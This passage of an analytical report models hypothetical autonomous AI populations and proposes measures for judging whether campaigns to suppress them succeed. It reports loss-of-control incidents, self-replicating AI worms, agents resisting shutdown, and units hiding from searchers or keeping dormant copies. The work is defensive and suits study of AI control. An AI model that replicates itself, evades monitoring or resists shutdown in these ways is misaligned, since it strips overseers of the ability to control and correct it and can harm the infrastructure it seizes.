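Outside that investigation, the number of known incidents depends heavily on who looks for them and who reports them. Simonnet reports that Anthropic and Meta did not detect their own incidents at the time. The incidents were found later, through a retrospective review of 141,000 evaluation runs and a message from a testing partner. The review is better evidence than a list of news stories because it covers a known number of runs, so the same company could repeat it next year and compare the rates.

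Public totals are much less comparable. According to Coleman's newsletter, a lawsuit by California's attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, of which the company had made 27 public. If the allegations are right, publishing every case would have roughly tripled the public total without any new incidents. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had announced a new system for disclosing incidents, along with six more cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Reported incidents may well therefore rise for a while even if OpenAI's agents behave no worse.

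Researchers have found some criminal uses of AI agents by luck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an attack on a telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its infrastructure. Researchers learned of it in November 2026 because the attacker had left more than 70 session transcripts in an unprotected directory. Google's investigators found another automated attack system on an unsecured server. Careless operators are therefore probably overrepresented among known cases. People ran both systems. In the telecoms case, the operator chose the target and sent the agent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop".

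### Ranking the traces

Bollinger and colleagues looked for signs that people without access to a company's internal records might use to detect AI systems outside human control. They reviewed research from several fields, interviewed 14 specialists, and rated 12 signs by how feasible and valuable each would be to monitor.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
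| Far more effort or sophistication than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
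| Public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security arrangements | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical fingerprints of the infrastructure agents use | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements that Bollinger and colleagues could not test on real cases, because nobody had confirmed any when they published in June 2026. They also wanted to detect loss of control in general, including cases where an authorised agent inside an institution gradually exceeds its instructions. They consider such cases the more urgent problem because AI systems already have the capabilities required.

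Someone trying to count an autonomous population would rank the traces differently. The two traces that score high on both measures concern how an AI system behaves when somebody can already see its output. Replication across infrastructure is much closer to a count of units, but it is the only trace that Bollinger and colleagues rate as hard for outsiders to monitor. They are most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models, since much of the most capable AI depends on a few large providers. But this only covers agents that use those providers, and the devices in Anthropic's experiments ran small models themselves. Most of the other traces would give an investigator a lead. A leaked access key, for example, shows that somebody could have used an account, but not how many agents did.

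### How many there might already be

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist as of September 2026, wrote of rogue AIs that he "wouldn't be terribly surprised if the number was greater than zero already" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, 2026). He thought any that existed were probably not very good at what they did and would not last long without substantial human support, but he expects there to be many in a few years. He therefore called for work on modelling their numbers and the resources they might command, and on detecting and managing them. In his view, this means accepting that pure containment or alignment will not work. He also expects the outcome to be much less catastrophic than people currently predict.

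Achiam gave no estimate, and there is little to base one on. A model would need figures for how fast units are added and lost, and for the share of them that investigators find. Without that share, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there are none. If an analyst starts out 50 per cent sure that no autonomous population exists, and current monitoring would miss one nine times out of ten, then finding nothing should raise that confidence to only 53 per cent, by the formula that Ramsey and colleagues use for declaring an eradication complete.

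Nobody has measured the real chance of a miss. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, which suggests the chance is high.

If early rogue AIs are short-lived, as Achiam guesses, they would be even harder to count. The number running on any one day could be far below the total for the year, just as a botnet's live population can be far below its footprint. Anyone publishing a count would need to give the dates it covers and how long a system had to keep running to be included.

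## Measures that would show whether an AI population is being suppressed

If investigators confirmed that an autonomous AI population existed, the companies whose machines it was using would start to remove it, probably with help from the police. Legislators and journalists would ask how the campaign was going. The easiest answers would be counts of instances deleted, accounts closed, computing time recovered and controlling agents shut down. These are all output measures, and an official who offers one as evidence of success relies on the same four premises as a general reporting a body count.

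### The easy counts

A cloud company can check its own logs to confirm that it stopped a running copy of a model, so a count of deleted instances should be more accurate than a body count. But the count does not measure how many units the company stopped, where a unit is an active system that can help add others. The company could report twelve deletions after stopping a single unit, or one deletion after erasing a stored copy that nobody was running.

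Closed accounts are just as easy to count, but they matter only if agents have trouble replacing them. Losing an account might set a unit back for days if the provider asks new customers for a passport and a bank card, but an agent could open another almost at once if the provider asks only for an email address. The total also includes real customers' accounts that were closed for looking suspicious, until those customers complain.

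Recovered computing time is the best of these as a measure of capacity, since no unit can run without it, but officials would have to estimate how much they had recovered. Suppose they take back 100 stolen servers whose owners would have noticed the theft within ten days anyway. The agents have lost 24,000 server-hours. An official who assumes the agents would have kept the servers for a year will report 876,000, the same kind of exaggeration as counting every seized dose of fentanyl as a life saved.

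Shutting down a controlling agent, which assigns work to others, could stop a whole group if the others cannot work without it. But a population may have no controller. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on an isolated network. Individual break-ins were unreliable, but the copies worked independently and kept trying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. Even where a controller exists, its successor can run the same model and may be exactly as capable, which is rarely true of a cartel boss's successor.

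The effect of any of these removals on harm depends on how the remaining agents respond. Agents that lose their paid accounts might break into more machines to keep running, so closing thousands of accounts could cause more break-ins.

Counts of removed units are most useful when the population cannot replace what it loses. If every unit depended on one company's model, and the company could recognise them all and refuse their requests, each unit it cut off would be a lasting loss. The company could not do this to a population that runs models on captured machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" once an agent leaves the infrastructure it was launched on and starts replicating. Defenders then have to remove units faster than the population adds them.

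### The growth equation

Crawley and Tanaka turn this condition into an equation. In its simpler form, each unit tries on its own to add more units:

*τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)*

*N* is the number of units, *dN/dt* is how fast that number is changing, and *τ* (tau) is the average time an attempt takes, which is also the time interval used here. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a successful attempt adds an average of *κ* (kappa) units. During each interval the population also loses a fraction *μ* (mu) of its existing units. The population grows if *κq* is larger than *μ* and shrinks if *κq* is smaller.

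The table compares two hypothetical campaigns against 1,000 units. In both, each successful attempt adds one unit (*κ* = 1), 30 per cent of attempts succeed (*q* = 0.3), and defenders cause all the losses.

| | Defenders remove 20% per interval | Defenders remove 35% per interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in population per interval | +10% | −5% |
| Units removed in the first interval | 200 | 350 |
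| Population after ten intervals | About 2,590 | About 600 |
| Units removed in the next interval | About 520 | About 210 |

The failing campaign looks better when judged by takedowns, because its takedowns more than double while those of the successful campaign fall by 40 per cent. The failing campaign also removes more units in total over the first ten intervals, about 3,190 against 2,810. These figures compound once per interval. If the population changes continuously, as in the equation, it reaches about 2,718 under the failing campaign and 607 under the successful one.

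Takedowns can also rise when a campaign starts to succeed. If the first campaign improved after ten intervals and began removing 35 per cent of the population in each interval, its takedowns would jump from about 520 to 910 just as the population started to shrink.

In a real population, some losses would have nothing to do with defenders, because units can run out of money or lose access to a machine. Units might also react to losses by trying harder to add others. If defenders raised the loss rate to 35 per cent and the success rate of attempts rose from 30 to 40 per cent in response, the population would grow by 5 per cent per interval. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test for such a reaction. Researchers give an agent a service to run, have an automated process periodically shut down parts of it, and check whether the agent tries to copy itself.

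People may also keep releasing new units. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) models a milder version of this problem, in which employees use AI tools without their employer's approval. Some of these tools create further tools, and their number grows exponentially if they do so faster than the employer retires them. Faster retirement stops the exponential growth but does not bring the number to zero, because employees keep adding tools. The same would be true of autonomous units. If people released 50 new units per interval during the successful campaign in the table, the population would stay at 1,000, because the new units would replace the 5 per cent it would otherwise lose.

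### Collaboration and the critical size

When units act independently, the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. If 1,000 units grow by 10 per cent per interval, so do 100. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that this changes when units collaborate. They replace *q* with *p(N)*, the probability that a joint attempt by all *N* units succeeds, and assume that a success lets the population add *κ* units for every existing one:

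*τ × dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)*

They derive *p(N)* by treating an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which a larger group can explore more fully:

*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)⁻ᵝ*

Here *p₀* is the success rate that researchers measured in a test with *N₀* units, and *β* (beta) measures how much the group gains from collaboration. In their example, a group of 16 units succeeds 10 per cent of the time and *β* is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. The population needs a 20 per cent success rate to replace its losses, which it reaches at about 463 units. It grows above that size and shrinks below it, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both cases.

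A critical size would give defenders a target. If *κ* is 1, so that the example's loss rate is 20 per cent, a population of 1,000 grows by about 2 per cent per interval. A single operation that removed 700 units would leave 300, which would then shrink by about 1 per cent per interval as long as the usual losses continued. Defenders could also raise the critical size by increasing the loss rate. It would rise from 82 at a loss rate of 15 per cent to about 2,930 at 25 per cent, so the original 1,000 units would then be too few to sustain themselves.

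The equation gives the average outcome, and any one population could behave quite differently. Taken literally, the model has all 1,000 units make one joint attempt per interval. The attempt fails about 78 per cent of the time, leaving 800 units, and otherwise succeeds, bringing the total to 1,800. The average is about 1,020, or growth of 2 per cent, but an official who waited for three falls in a row before announcing success would see them in the first three intervals almost half the time.

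Nobody has tested whether real AI populations have a critical size. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not offer 463 as a forecast. They assume that the mix of units stays the same, that defenders remove the same fraction of a population whatever its size, that computing power and other resources never become scarce, and that a group's useful work rises in proportion to its size. Any of these assumptions could easily be wrong. For example, a large population might be easier to notice, and its loss rate would then rise as it grew.

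The critical size is also very sensitive to *β*. The closest available evidence comes from an OpenAI test of how well groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents could exploit known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka's estimates of *β* from that test range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Putting those values into the example gives critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the test had only three group sizes and did not involve adding units.

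Crawley and Tanaka also work out what happens if larger groups collaborate less efficiently.

| How useful work changes with population | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly than the population | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off | Above about 550 |
| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

In the congested case, a population that gets started would settle at around 2,610. If defenders cut it to 2,000, it would recover. They would have to cut it below 761 before it began to shrink on its own. These figures apply only if the units cannot avoid congestion, for instance by splitting into separate groups.

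### Warning signs and what they omit

Governments have done little to prepare to measure any of this. A RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders.

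*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

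This scale is reasonable for deciding when to worry, but it would be poor for judging a campaign under way. Its levels do not depend on the number of units, so a population could halve or double without changing the level. The scale also sets no period within which incidents count.

### A small set of measures

The measures below would track the AI population itself. Some come directly from work on AI. Others are inferred from research on drugs, wildlife and botnets, and nobody has tried them on an AI population.

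| Measure | Who could collect it | Reading that would mean failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units added and lost per interval | Cloud companies and companies that run models | Additions match or exceed losses over several intervals | Crawley and Tanaka |
| Estimated number of units, with its uncertainty | Monitoring teams with separate sensors | The whole range is above the level the campaign set | Inferred from wildlife and botnet research |
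| Computing power and money held | Cloud companies, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Holdings grow | Partly Somani and colleagues and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| Cost of adding a unit | Investigators with captured records, and authorised testers | Cost stays level or falls | Inferred from drug prices |
| Time to recover after a takedown | Monitors who were watching beforehand | Recovery is as fast as before, or faster | Inferred from booter takedowns |
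| Harm | Insurers, hospitals, banks and national cybersecurity agencies | Harm stays level or rises | Partly Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| Share of authorised test agents that searchers find | A body independent of the searchers | Share falls, or is too low for an empty search to mean much | Partly Canale and Soulis |

Comparing additions with losses is the most direct way to tell whether a population is being suppressed, but defenders will usually know more about the losses because they cause many of them. Suppose a population adds 300 units in an interval and loses 250. If monitors record half of the additions and 90 per cent of the losses, they will report 150 added and 225 lost, and the population will seem to have shrunk by 75 when it grew by 50. Monitors should also record when each unit started running, so that they do not count an old one they have just discovered as an addition.

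An estimate of the population's size avoids this problem but is slow to show change. If each estimate could be 30 per cent too high or too low, a population growing by 10 per cent per interval would nearly double, over almost seven intervals, before the ranges around the first and latest estimates stopped overlapping. Officials should therefore report the range as well as the best estimate, and not describe a small fall as progress when the ranges overlap.

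A population's computing power and money indicate what it could do next. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could use about $75 worth of a commercial model's output a day. At that price, 1,000 agents would spend $75,000 a day, and savings of $5 million would keep them running for more than two months after defenders cut off all their income. A low balance can mislead, though, because agents that steal computing power need much less money. Agents that run an open-weight model (one with published weights) on a captured machine have no bill to inspect.

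The cost of adding a unit to an AI population plays the same role as the price of a drug in a campaign against traffickers. If each attempt costs $30 and 30 per cent of attempts succeed, adding one unit each, a new unit costs $100 on average. Better defences that halved the success rate would raise this to $200. But the cost could also fall for reasons unrelated to the campaign, such as a cheaper model, just as a good harvest lowers the price of cocaine. Estimates based on captured records may be too high if the records come mainly from careless agents that waste money. Authorised testers could get a steadier figure by trying to add units on computers set aside for the purpose, but this would not show what agents were spending elsewhere.

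Monitors can use recovery time to estimate how fast a population is growing, even when they cannot see the additions. If defenders remove 40 per cent of a population that grows by 10 per cent per interval, it will return to its old size after five to six intervals. If it takes ten or eleven after a similar operation the following year, growth has slowed to about 5 per cent. Monitors have to measure the return of units or of the harm they do, because the return of a name or website is much weaker evidence of recovery. Vu and colleagues found that some booter operators kept spare domains and extended customers' subscriptions to compensate for the interruption. An outsider who timed only the site's return would not have known whether the customers came back.

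The campaign exists to reduce harm, so the people running it should not be the ones who record that harm. A hospital or insurer can usually report how much harm an attack caused, but may not know whether an autonomous unit, an agent under someone's control or a person carried it out. Recorded harm will also rise if governments make incident reporting mandatory, as Somani and colleagues suggest they consider. Records from insurers that have counted losses in the same way for years would be a useful check.

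Test agents are the only item in the table that shows how well the searchers find agents. An independent body would place harmless agents, built so that they could not add others, on machines whose owners had agreed, and record how many the searchers found. Canale and Soulis did something similar on one computer with 12 synthetic agents. Their detector found every agent in most runs, but it missed an agent that connected only intermittently in about two scans out of three. It also missed very short-lived agents and those inside a virtual Linux system. As with dummy cargoes at customs, the result would overstate the searchers' success if real agents hid more carefully than the test agents.

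No organisation could collect all of this alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents on the open internet have no central authority over them. Cloud companies can see what runs on their own machines, but some let business customers turn off logging of their agents' activity. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want these companies to have formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors. The companies would have reasons to withhold data, including customers' privacy and the embarrassment of hosting the agents. Even without their data, outsiders could follow harm, recovery and test results.

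### Dormant copies

The number of active units could fall to zero while stored copies survived. Operators of illegal services already keep similar reserves. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter, or DDoS-for-hire service, whose operator registered a replacement domain in June 2018 and left it unused. When the FBI seized the old domain that December, the new one became one of the million most popular sites in the world within three days.

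Counting copies would seldom show whether an AI population is being suppressed. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, and a copy that nobody is running produces no traffic to detect. Counting would be more useful for a leaked private model, because destroyed copies may be hard to replace, but investigators would rarely know how many were left.

A campaign can instead plan to keep searching after its count reaches zero. If the campaign disbanded, one copy restarted and nothing else removed units, the population would grow by 30 per cent per interval at the success rate in the independent example, and would pass 1,000 in 27 intervals. It would have no critical size to reach first, because without losses to replace, even a small group with a slight chance of success would grow.

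### A few units that do most of the harm

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which 70 per cent of rogue AIs just try to earn money and only 3 per cent are destructive. Governments target the most harmful first, but the total still rises from about 100,000 in November 2026 to 1 million in early 2027. The scenario is fictional, but such a lopsided population is plausible.

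Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 units did most of the damage. Removing 2,000 of them would prevent much of that damage but reduce the population by only 2 per cent, while removing 30,000 of the money-earners would reduce it by 30 per cent with little effect on harm. Officials should therefore estimate the number of destructive units separately where they can, and give more weight to recorded harm than to population size.

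The rest of the population would still matter. In Ånestrand's story, some of the other AIs turn destructive, so the dangerous group never disappears. Money-earning units could also pay for computing power that destructive ones later used. A campaign that ignored the other AIs because they seemed harmless might have to remove another 3,000 units every year.

### Evasion that looks like decline

If searchers find fewer units each month, the population may be shrinking, or the units may have learned to hide. Test agents can help to show which. Suppose searchers remove 400 units in a month when they are finding 40 per cent of the test agents, and 200 units in a month half a year later. If they still find 40 per cent of the test agents, the population has probably fallen from about 1,000 to 500. If they now find only 20 per cent, it is still about 1,000.

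Testers would have to copy new evasion methods from captured units to keep the test agents as hard to find as the real ones, and they would always be somewhat behind. They could check their results against signs that are harder for an active population to hide, such as the computing power it uses. If takedowns halve but stolen computing power does not, the searchers are probably missing more than they think. Units that stopped working would escape this check too, but they would do no harm until they restarted.

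### When there is no time for a trend

These measures are useful only if a campaign can watch the population for several intervals and change course. An attack on power grids or hospitals might do intolerable damage within the first interval. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and that at the highest warning levels the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. Somani and colleagues think containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

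*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. A chart of additions and losses over the past ten intervals would be of limited use for those tasks, even if the data were available.

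Governments would need to agree in advance on events that would trigger action regardless of the trend, such as confirmation that a unit could control part of a power grid. How much confirmation they require should depend partly on the harm that acting on a false alarm would do. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most extreme responses, which include shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Either could do enormous harm to people, so a government would want strong evidence that the threat was real and that milder measures had failed.

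Routine measurement could supply some of that evidence, because officials who had tracked a population from the start would know whether ordinary takedowns had ever slowed its growth. It would help much less in judging whether an internet shutdown had worked, because most sensors would go offline along with the agents, and recorded activity would drop to nearly zero whether or not any units had survived. The first useful reading would come after connections were restored, when survivors could start adding units again.
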